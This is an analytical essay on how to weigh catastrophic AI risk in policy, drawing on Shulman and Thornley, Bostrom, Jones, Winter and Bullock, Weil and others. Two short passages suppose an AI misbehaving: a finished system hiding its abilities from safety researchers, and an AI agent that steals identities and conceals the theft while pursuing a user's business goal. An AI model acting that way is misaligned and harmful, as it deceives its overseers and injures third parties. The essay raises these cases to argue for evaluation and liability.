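Suppose economists ask 10,000 people how much each would pay to reduce their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. If the average answer is $700, the group would pay $7 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $7 million the value of a statistical life. It doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for $7 million, because people want far more money, in proportion, to accept a large risk than a small one.

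According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, American agencies mostly infer the value of a statistical life from how much more employers have to pay for dangerous work. European agencies tend to ask people directly. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Agencies also discount the future, counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. At 7% a year, a benefit of $1 million in ten years counts as about $508,000 now. The usual reasons are that money can earn a return in the meantime and that people are impatient.

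Cost-benefit analysis already involves some value judgments. A poor person may be willing to pay less for safety only because she has less money. If an agency used the amount each person would pay, it would give a farmer in Chad much less weight than an engineer in San Francisco. It can use one average figure for everyone instead, but it needs a moral reason to do that, since the people it studied gave different answers.

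### Is catastrophe worth preventing for the living alone?

Shulman and Thornley apply this method to catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The AI figure may be too high for this purpose, because Ord was estimating the chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential, which it could do without killing five billion people.

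They propose a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

The world has fewer than nine billion people, so a catastrophe that killed five billion would kill at least five-ninths of Americans if everyone were equally at risk. The package therefore reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, it prevents 181,500 deaths on average, which are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Discounting that for ten years at 7% leaves a benefit of $646 billion, well above the cost.

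Most of these inputs are deliberately unfavourable to the package. The value of a life is at the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the discount rate is the highest that American agencies normally use, and the calculation excludes benefits to foreigners. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, and that share alone is worth $517 billion. With the department's main figure, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or twenty times the cost.

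The weakest input is the reduction in risk. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. This restates the estimate without giving much evidence for it. The estimate does have some room for error, because the package would still break even if it prevented a catastrophe in only about one in 1,600.

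AI accounts for only about $10 billion of the package, and most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics. By the same method, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000. This is a good argument for funding research, but it is less useful for deciding how to constrain developers. R might pass the same test, since reports cost little to write. T could delay a medicine, so an analyst would have to subtract the deaths caused by the delay from the lives saved by testing.

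### What the argument from future generations would demand

Shulman and Thornley could have reached a much larger number by counting the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with how the distant future goes, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of happy lives. Shulman and Thornley think acting on this argument would demand too much of a democracy. If the loss is that large, even a tiny reduction in the risk would justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive.

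A government that acted on it might raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care and parks. It might build underground colonies whose residents would live permanently apart from everyone else, ready to rebuild civilisation. It might also slow any technology with even a slight risk of causing extinction, so people would miss out on cures. Voters would soon remove such a government, so Shulman and Thornley call the policy "democratically unacceptable".

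They think longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Many of the best ways to prevent extinction are also good ways to save people now alive, and each further measure tends to achieve less. For example, if a risk starts at 1% and two safeguards each halve it, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter. Governments could also count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If every American were willing to pay $5 a year for refuges where survivors could restart civilisation, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

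This is a sensible compromise, but it depends partly on a prediction about voters, who can change their minds. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences. The compromise also isn't neutral in the dispute about values, because it gives people not yet born exactly as much weight as living citizens will pay for. The party devoted to future generations could accept that as a fair rule for a democracy and still think it is the wrong measure of how much those people matter.

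### Bostrom's risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make the longtermist case in earlier work. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he sets future generations aside and asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people who exist now. He thus takes a person-affecting view, like the welfare party in the invented legislature. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will. About 170,000 people die every day while humanity waits.

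His simplest case compares launching immediately with never launching. Without a launch, the average person has about 40 years left, because life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07% a year, the average person would live about another 1,400 years. If the chance that the launch kills everyone is *x*, launching gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

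The arithmetic is right. At a 97% risk, people could expect 42 more years of life on average, compared with 40 if nobody launched. But the acceptable risk is this high almost entirely because of the assumption that people would live another 1,400 years if the launch succeeded. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

This risk is also far larger than the ones economists use to value lives. Someone who would pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death hasn't thereby agreed to a 97% chance of death in return for a very long life. Bostrom accepts that few people would take even a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so he treats the simplest case as a starting point.

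### How long to wait

Developers could also launch later, after making the system safer. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch and that research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a constant percentage each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of dying before the launch.

The best wait in years is (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)], where *p* is the initial risk and *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ (1/40) before a successful launch and *m*₁ (1/1,400) after it. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. Discounting future years of life adds the discount rate to the *m*₀ in the numerator. This table gives the best wait without discounting, then with a discount rate of 3%.

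| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None; none | 8 months; 2.6 years | 2.6 years; 2.6 years |
| 50% | None; 29 years | 9 years; 11 years | 4 years; 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years; 76 years | 14 years; 16 years | 5 years; 5 years |

When safety improves very fast, a fairly safe system is available soon, so people needn't wait long. When it improves very slowly, waiting may not be worth the deaths in the meantime. Bostrom concludes that the best delays are mostly modest, and that long ones are best only when the initial risk is very high and progress falls within a certain range. This conclusion fits much of the table, but not the cases of slow progress, where discounting can change the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

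Discounting has a large effect because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. In the simplest case, a 3% discount rate lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%, and the 7% rate that Shulman and Thornley used lowers it to 26%. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as the next year of life.

The better life would be after a successful launch, the stronger the reason to launch sooner. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and people discount the future at 3% a year, the best wait is 11 years when life after success is no better than life now, and about 7 years when it is twice as good. However much better it would be, they should still wait between three and four years, because they have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

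Bostrom also allows for diminishing returns, since ten extra years may matter more to someone who would otherwise have 30 than to someone who would otherwise have 1,390. Using a typical estimate from health economics, he finds somewhat longer waits and fewer cases in which launching immediately is best. In the simplest case, the estimate lowers the cutoff only from 97% to about 93%. But economists based such estimates on ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether they apply to a choice about living for a thousand years.

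The case for hurrying weakens if doctors find another way to slow ageing. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they might prefer to launch in 50 years, since most of them could expect to be alive then. He doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is, although it could change the answer more than many of the inputs he varies.

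### When to pause

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects researchers to make their fastest progress on safety just after they have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they could then study the actual system and use it to help with the research. After a year or so, they would have solved the easier problems and progress would slow. He therefore often favours a pause of months or a few years at that stage, and sometimes faster development before it.

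In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and developers test it while they improve it. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This approach resembles T more than N or P. Bostrom assumes fairly weak tests, which a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five, and still finds that testing helps.

But the case for a late pause depends heavily on the burst of safety research he assumes. If researchers learned little from the finished system, or if it hid its abilities from them, a pause of a few months might achieve almost nothing. A late pause would also require people to stop just when the commercial and military rewards for continuing were greatest.

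Bostrom doubts that governments would handle a pause well. They might act too early, exempt the military, or drive the work to less careful countries. Computer chips could keep improving during a ban, making AI progress sudden and more dangerous once the ban ended. The ban might also never end. He would prefer the leading developer to use its lead over competitors to pause, because this would need no new enforcement powers and would end when they caught up. He admits that leads are now only a few months, which leaves little time for safety work. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

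### Would the patient agree to the operation?

Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom counts only existing people, and considers little about them except how long and how well they live. He thinks most people would be baffled by an offer to risk extinction in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. A surgeon also needs the patient's consent, which Bostrom doesn't discuss.

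Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families. Grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but the young might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, so he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. The wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out in this way, because hardly anyone has the opposite wish.

Even a limited concern for humanity's survival can justify a much longer wait. In the table's case with an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, without discounting, people who care only about their own expected years should launch after eight months, when the risk is still 19%. If they would give up a tenth of those years to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 11 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%. With an initial risk of 50%, the same sacrifice would extend the wait from 9 years to nearly 20 and again reduce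 the risk from 19% to 6%.

This only requires counting something that many existing people want, not accepting that future people matter as much as present ones. Shulman and Thornley's method can count this wish because it includes what citizens would pay for moral reasons, while Bostrom's main calculation leaves the wish out.

Bostrom's measure also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 97% of people. In a footnote, he says the risk can stand more generally for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. In the simplest case, the measure would then favour killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, which nearly everyone would find monstrous. One could answer that deliberately killing people is worse than allowing a risky technology, or that such an unequal result is unfair even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.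 Both answers are plausible, but they depend on values that a count of expected years leaves out.

The benefits also might not reach everyone. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving them priority is a reason to hurry. That may be true if they receive the new treatments, but a farmer in Chad who shared the danger and couldn't afford the medicine would have no such reason to hurry.

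Häggström suspects that Bostrom's disclaimers let him defend haste and deny responsibility for it. That suspicion seems partly unfair, because the paper's subtitle refers to "existing people" and Bostrom says clearly that he has left other perspectives for later work. But Bostrom states without qualification that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery rather than Russian roulette. A reader who thinks extinction is much worse than eight billion separate deaths has no reason to accept that comparison.

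### How much is more wealth worth?

AI could also make people richer, and in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones examines how much risk that would justify. He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year people use it. He calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to explore what else the answer depends on.

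How long people should use the AI depends above all on how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. If it loses value slowly, so that a 10% rise in consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, they should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33% chance of extinction. If it loses value somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% rather than 1%, they should not use the AI at all in either case.

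Jones also considers a single gamble in which the AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises annual growth from 2% to 10%. This table gives the highest risk worth taking for different values of gamma, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
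| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% |

With a gamma of 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, so infinite wealth is hardly better than rapid growth. On Jones's scale, an average American's wellbeing today is 6, and no amount of money could raise it above 7. That limit doesn't apply to gains from longer life, so halving the death rate makes a much larger gamble acceptable. Much of the difference between Jones's lower cutoffs and Bostrom's 97% arises because Bostrom's patients are gambling for many more years of life, while Jones's consumers are gambling mostly for money.

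*Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the gamma that people show in their own choices at around 1.5. With that value, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10% for growth alone. But those choices involve people's own money, so someone could accept the estimate and still deny that a government should use it to decide when to risk everyone's lives.

Caring more about the future can even increase the risk that seems worth taking. With a gamma of 2 and infinite consumption, reducing the discount rate lowers Jones's cutoff from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. But this increase assumes that people must take the gamble now or never get the longer lives. If they could wait for a safer AI or get the medicine another way, those who care most about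 future generations would have little reason to hurry.

### Which inputs are facts?

Most of the inputs combine a question that evidence could settle with one that it couldn't.

| Input | What evidence could settle | What remains a value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | How dangerous the system is and how fast research makes it safer | How cautious to be while nobody knows |
| Life after success | Whether AI would cure ageing, and for whom | Whether a person's thousandth year matters as much as their fortieth |
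| Value of a statistical life | What people pay to avoid small risks | Whether a poor person's life should count for less |
| Discount rate | What investments earn and how impatient people are | Whether a government should be equally impatient |
| Gamma | How people take risks with their own money | Whether the same attitude should govern a risk of extinction |
| Who counts | Whom a policy affects, and what citizens would pay to help others | How much foreigners and people not yet born matter in themselves |

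Cost-benefit analysis can clarify a dispute by separating these questions. If the welfare and future-generations parties disagree about T, they can check whether they used different risks or counted different people, but they still have to choose the entries in the right-hand column themselves.

### False precision

The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch doubts that such numbers belong in the debate at all. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that the numbers make guesses look scientific. A casino can learn the odds of a roulette wheel by watching many spins, but humanity has never built superintelligence, so a survey of experts can collect only their personal judgments.

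Critics also object that cost-benefit analysis favours whatever is easy to count. A 1% chance of saving trillions of future lives will outweigh any present injustice, while dignity and basic rights don't fit into the calculation. The result reflects a utilitarian view, on which enough benefit to some people can outweigh a serious wrong to others, even though the calculation looks neutral.

The complaint about trillions of lives is sound against some longtermists but not against Shulman and Thornley or Bostrom's paper, which leave those lives out. The complaint about guesses applies to all of them. Shulman and Thornley's benefit depends on their own estimate of how much the package would reduce the risk, and the wait that Bostrom's paper finds best can change by decades depending on inputs that nobody has measured. The complaint about rights applies too, because both analyses would let small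 benefits to very many people outweigh a few deaths.

But refusing to use numbers doesn't remove the guesses. Loi and colleagues suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy and leave societies unable to deal with existential threats, and they call this route to collapse about as plausible as collapse from misaligned AI. That is also a judgment about probability, and it would be easier to challenge if it came with a range. Decision theorists have long used personal probabilities for one-off events, and a legislature has to act on some view of the danger even if it never states one. A more reasonable response to false precision is to vary the inputs widely and trust only the conclusions that don't change much.

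### What survives a wide range of inputs

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applied cost-benefit analysis to spending on AI safety. He ran ten million simulations with no weight on future generations, varying the risk of extinction from 0 to 2%, the value of a life, the time before the danger arrives and how well spending works. In 65% of the runs, the best policy was to spend at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk. In 33%, it was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

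Jones chose the ranges himself, so these percentages aren't the odds that spending is justified. But they show that a person can want a large safety budget without caring about future generations or thinking extinction likely. One per cent of American income is about $280 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley's whole package averages $40 billion. Anyone who rejects even modest spending has to believe that the danger is negligible or that nobody knows how to reduce it.

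The numbers give much less support to any precise cutoff or launch date, because figures such as 97% or a two-year delay depend mostly on assumptions. Launching immediately whatever the risk isn't a robust conclusion either, since discounting alone can halve the acceptable risk.

These models also don't rule out P for people who care only about the living. P would end once developers had shown superintelligence to be safe, so the harm it causes depends on how long that takes. If the initial risk is 80%, falls by 1% a year, and people discount at 3%, the best wait in Bostrom's model is 76 years, by which time most people now alive would be dead. The welfare party ranks P last because it expects patients to die waiting for cures. If it came to believe that an early launch would probably kill those patients too, it could rank P first without changing its values.

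## Do some measures make sense on almost any view?

The calculated best date to launch superintelligence can move by decades when one input changes, and nobody knows the right inputs. A legislature might therefore look for measures worth taking whichever inputs are right. The usual candidates keep choices open, for example by collecting information and training officials, and the usual argument for them comes from finance.

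### Why irreversible harm changes the choice

In finance, an option is a right, but not a duty, to do something later. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Suppose a new AI system has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that releasing it would bring a gain of 10 units if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. Releasing it now is worth 4.5 units on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100), so a regulator who had to choose between now and never should allow it. But suppose a year of study would reveal whether the system is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the gain by a tenth. Waiting is then worth 8.55 units on average (0.95 × 9), because the regulator will release the system only if it is safe. The difference of 4.05 units is the option value of waiting.

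If people could withdraw a dangerous system after losing only 5 units, releasing it now would be worth 9.25 units, and waiting would be a mistake. Waiting would also be a mistake if people learned nothing from the year of study, since the regulator would face the same gamble a year later with less to gain. So waiting makes sense when the harm is irreversible and people will learn something in the meantime.

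Someone must also be able to act on what they learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about when companies should adopt AI, cautions that a sequence of decisions counts as an option only if there is a credible right to choose later and a real decision left to make. A government would gain nothing by waiting to discover that a model was dangerous if it had no power over the model and no staff who understood it.

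Irreversibility can also mean the loss of something irreplaceable, not just of flexibility. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. He distinguishes the economists' idea of option value from the idea, common in environmental ethics, that some losses are different in kind. Option value requires only uncertainty and a chance to learn, while the other idea requires a judgment about what is irreplaceable, which the four parties in the invented legislature might each make differently.

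People can also learn about a technology by using it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns both by waiting, which delays the gains, and by scaling up, which risks irreversible harm. The company cares less about harm than the public does, or gains more from success. Their solution is a speed limit that changes with the evidence. The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the company from going further for now. The company may go slower, and the public has no reason to object. A company that worries less than the public does will hold back only if it has learned something or hopes to learn something by waiting.

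Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, even if the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or wants. But the regulator sets the limit by weighing the public's gains against its losses, so it still has to know what the *public* wants, and the four parties would set different limits.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also find in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

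Opponents of regulation can also appeal to option value. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators also hold an option, which they give up when they pass a law before they understand the problem. He adds that waiting would not leave AI unregulated, since more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents already bear on it.

This is a fair point about T, which would create a new testing body on limited evidence. But a bad law, unlike a catastrophe, can be undone, even if legislatures rarely repeal one. Rinehart's option also has little value unless officials learn something while they wait. He thinks that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention, which seems to support R more than N.

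### What preparation is worth

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein uses option theory to argue that when regulators don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay for the ability to prevent it later.

Suppose this ability costs 1 unit, which pays for engineers, secure computers and a legal right to see developers' test results. If AI proves dangerous, the officials will avert a loss of 200 units, and if AI proves safe, the money is wasted. The purchase is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 0.5%, because the expected loss averted is then more than 1 unit.

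An optimist who puts the chance of danger at 1% and a pessimist who puts it at 30% can therefore both vote for it without settling who is right.

| Chance of danger | Expected loss averted | Net benefit if capacity costs 1 | Net benefit if it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| 30% | 60 | 59 | 55 |

In the last column, the optimist also fears state power. She expects officials to misuse what they learn, or to look for reasons to use their new authority, and she counts that danger as 4 units on top of the money. The threshold rises to 2.5%, and she votes no, although her view of AI hasn't changed. The pessimist doesn't recognise the danger she has added, and no evidence about AI will remove it from her calculation.

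The example thus handles disagreement about facts much better than disagreement about values. People can disagree enormously about a probability and still all put it above a low threshold. But the threshold is low only because everyone agrees that preparation is a small burden and the loss is large, and both of those are partly value judgments. Someone who counts future generations would put the loss far above 200, which doesn't threaten the agreement, but someone who values limited government may put the burden above 1, which can end the agreement.

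People can also disagree about the measure because they disagree about the facts. If officials would avert the loss only half the time, the threshold would double from 0.5% to 1%, and the optimist, who puts the chance of danger at 1%, would be indifferent. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% would refuse even on the original terms.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026) make the fullest case for this kind of preparation in *Radical Optionality*. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term and to build the ability to regulate it well as fast as they can.

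They start from four assumptions. Within ten years, AI may well change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what AI systems that powerful will be able to do, what good and harm they will bring, or how best to govern them. Governments will inevitably have to exercise some oversight of a technology with such large military uses. The institutions for that oversight take years to build, so it will be too late to start once the systems exist.

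Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology can reject the opening assumption, which Winter and Bullock don't try to defend. Their assumption about oversight looks more plausible than it did when they published the essay in April 2026, because federal officials held back particular models two months later.

Most of their measures produce information, and Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider this the main job of frontier regulation for now. Developers would publish some facts about their models and report the more sensitive ones privately to a federal agency. Auditors would later check whether each company's safety policies are adequate and whether the company follows them. Employees could warn officials of a serious danger without losing their jobs, even if nobody had broken a law. Winter and Bullock think the burden would be very light. They say a reporting rule proposed under President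 Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

Other measures build expertise. Governments would fund testing bodies, hire more specialists than they currently need, and perhaps keep a reserve of private-sector experts for emergencies. They would also help developers protect model weights, because a government can't control a system that a foreign power has stolen.

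Winter and Bullock would rather have an agency than a statute define "frontier model", so that officials can update the definition. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after legislators passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

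They call the strategy radical because of how much they would spend on it. They argue that governments should be willing to devote an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" to it, because even a 5% chance of some positive impact on such an important technology would repay the cost a thousand times over. This doesn't follow, since a positive impact can be tiny. Spending that much also weakens the best feature of their argument, which is that optimists and pessimists can support the same measures. In the capacity example, the optimist should pay up to 2 units and the pessimist up to 60, so both should support a programme that costs 1, but only the pessimist should support one that costs 40.

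Critics also worry that a regulator with the capacity to intervene may start to do so where it isn't needed. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the regulator, which they think is better than deliberately making it incompetent. Another objection is that flexible agencies are less answerable to voters than legislatures are. Winter and Bullock grant this, but think an unprepared government is more likely to panic and take over AI development altogether. Some critics fear that officials will use new powers against their opponents. Winter and Bullock answer that they have left out the most dangerous powers, such as wider emergency authority over companies, and that being good at testing models does not make a government good at oppressing people. Others would leave the work to private regulators, but Winter and Bullock point out that somebody competent has to license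 those regulators.

These answers are reasonable for reports and whistleblowers. They are less convincing for flexible definitions, which are meant to give officials more discretion without requiring them to go back to the legislature. In a later article, Bullock (2026) concedes that he can't promise nobody will abuse the new authority. He claims only that radical optionality is better than the status quo "under most worldviews".

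That claim is plausible for the advice to build capacity, but Winter and Bullock also advise governments not to restrict development yet, which is much more controversial. The preview page for their essay lists a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published essay leaves this out, which makes the case for building capacity acceptable to more people. But it later includes a similar belief, a rough rule that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. Without some such rule, it is hard to see why a deeply uncertain government should let development continue while it prepares. The party devoted to future generations could vote for every measure and still want P in the meantime.

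### Preparing for the worst case

That party might appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they are certain it will occur. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild version, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread in 1998 went further and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

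Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts mild versions of the precautionary principle as sensible. He objects to a strong version that demands regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health or safety, no matter how speculative the evidence or how high the cost. Regulation also creates possible risks, so this version forbids both regulating and not regulating. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the usual reply that hardly anyone defends a principle triggered by every risk, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal.

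The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to say exactly when precaution is justified. He begins with a rule called maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, the rule is too timid. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin picks the former because 6 is more than 5. Gardiner therefore follows Rawls in restricting it to situations that meet four conditions:

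1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate of them is extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes nobody could accept.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

His everyday example is insurance, where a householder pays a premium she will hardly miss to rule out ruin. The requirement of realism excludes precautions against disasters that are merely imaginable. Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement", according to Hopster, a philosopher who has written on how plausible a catastrophe must be to justify precautions.

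P has trouble meeting the second condition. The party devoted to future generations may care little about getting new medicines some decades early, compared with humanity's survival. But the condition fails for the welfare party, because to them those medicines are a matter of life and death. That party might add that the guaranteed minimum under a ban is also unacceptable, because for a dying patient it is death. Gardiner's conditions clarify the disagreement but don't resolve it.

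Capacity meets the conditions much more easily. In the example, it reduces the worst possible loss from 200 to 1. If AI turns out to be safe, people give up only the 1 unit they would have saved without it. Under a rival rule, minimax regret, people minimise how much worse they could do than the best available choice, so missed benefits count as well as harms. This rule also favours capacity, which reduces the largest possible regret from 199 to 1. People who disagree about how to decide under uncertainty can therefore still agree to invest in capacity.

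*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule can capture what precaution requires, and proposes the varied safety practices of navigation as a model instead. If so, that is another reason not to base a ban on any particular precautionary rule.

Precaution can also be a reason not to delay. Winter and Bullock suggest that a powerful AI in the right hands might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that a richer society might spend more on avoiding disasters. If one worst case is extinction caused by AI and another is extinction that AI would have prevented, maximin gives no reason to prefer delay. Bostrom makes another version of this argument when he points out that people die every day while humanity waits. These arguments don't show that the dangers are equal on both sides, but they do mean that someone has to compare them, and no one can do that using a principle that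 covers only the risks of technology.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, identifies a further difficulty with the precautionary principle in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Suppose precaution applies once the chance of extinction reaches 1%, and each new model adds a tenth of a percentage point. Judged individually, each release is well below the threshold and brings real benefits, so the principle may even require it. But twenty releases together carry a risk of about 2%, so the principle recommends caution. Häggström warned against judging releases one at a time, but Vredenburgh argues that the principle doesn't specify whether to judge them individually or together. She expects politicians to take the short-term view, as they have with climate change.

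She also discusses a risk that builds gradually as AI spreads through connected systems, until a shock brings them down together. Similarly, before the financial crisis, no single bank's decision to hold less cash seemed dangerous. Central banks now run stress tests on the whole system. A legislature that can't agree on when precautions should start could still fund someone to monitor the combined risk.

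### Leaving the estimate to developers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *The case for AI liability* (2025) that lawmakers can adopt liability law without estimating how dangerous AI is, because it makes a company pay only after someone has been hurt. Rules that require or forbid something in advance, he says, need agreement about that danger. Liability can therefore appeal to a citizen who expects many accidents while giving an executive who expects none little to fear.

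Weil thinks ordinary negligence law would do this badly. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have done. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether a developer used established safety techniques, not whether anyone should have built such a system yet. He prefers strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. The developer then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including ones no regulator has thought of.

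This matters most for people who have no dealings with the company, because unlike customers, they can't switch to a competitor. Weil imagines a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to steal people's identities and hides the theft, so the user is blameless. Under existing Rhode Island law, the victims would have to identify a particular precaution that the developer should have taken. Weil helped design a state bill, SB 358, that would hold the developer liable if the conduct would have been wrongful in a human and neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

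Weil is right that legislators can pass such a law without agreeing on the risk. But the disagreement still matters, because each developer decides how careful to be based on its own estimate. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage. A company that puts the chance at 1% expects to pay $100 million and has good reason to spend heavily on safety, while one that puts it at one in 100,000 expects to pay $100,000 and has little reason to. If the second company has underestimated the risk, other people will be the first to be harmed.

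A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the deterrent effect of liability stops growing once the damage exceeds the company's assets, and no payment can compensate the dead. Liability is therefore weakest for the harms that divide the four parties most. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some defenders of precaution treat harm that nobody can fully compensate as a reason to act in advance. It seems right to rely on precaution for those harms and on liability for the ones a company can compensate.

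Compulsory insurance and punitive damages could partly fix the problems with liability, and Weil has also supported both, according to Bullock. But both require someone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary. An insurer needs that estimate to set a premium, and a court needs it to punish a near miss in proportion to what might have happened.

Strict liability can also deter too much. If an AI system saves the lives of people who never pay the developer, the developer bears the full cost of its accidents but receives only part of the value of its successes. The welfare party would have to count this against strict liability. For moderate accidents, though, liability complements R well, since published safety plans and incident reports would help victims prove what happened.

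### Cheap measures and their rivals

Collecting reports and hiring engineers doesn't delay any medicine, but more extensive measures could. The preview page of Winter and Bullock's essay includes "voluntary and mandatory government testing regimes" before release. Mandatory tests could delay medicines, just as T could, so we could no longer say that the measures cost only taxpayers' money. Even a reporting duty can lead to delay if officials respond to every worrying report by asking the company to wait.

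Supporters of strict rules have the opposite worry, that a modest measure will satisfy legislators who would otherwise have passed a stronger one. Winter and Bullock tell them to support it anyway, since an international treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance of being adopted soon.

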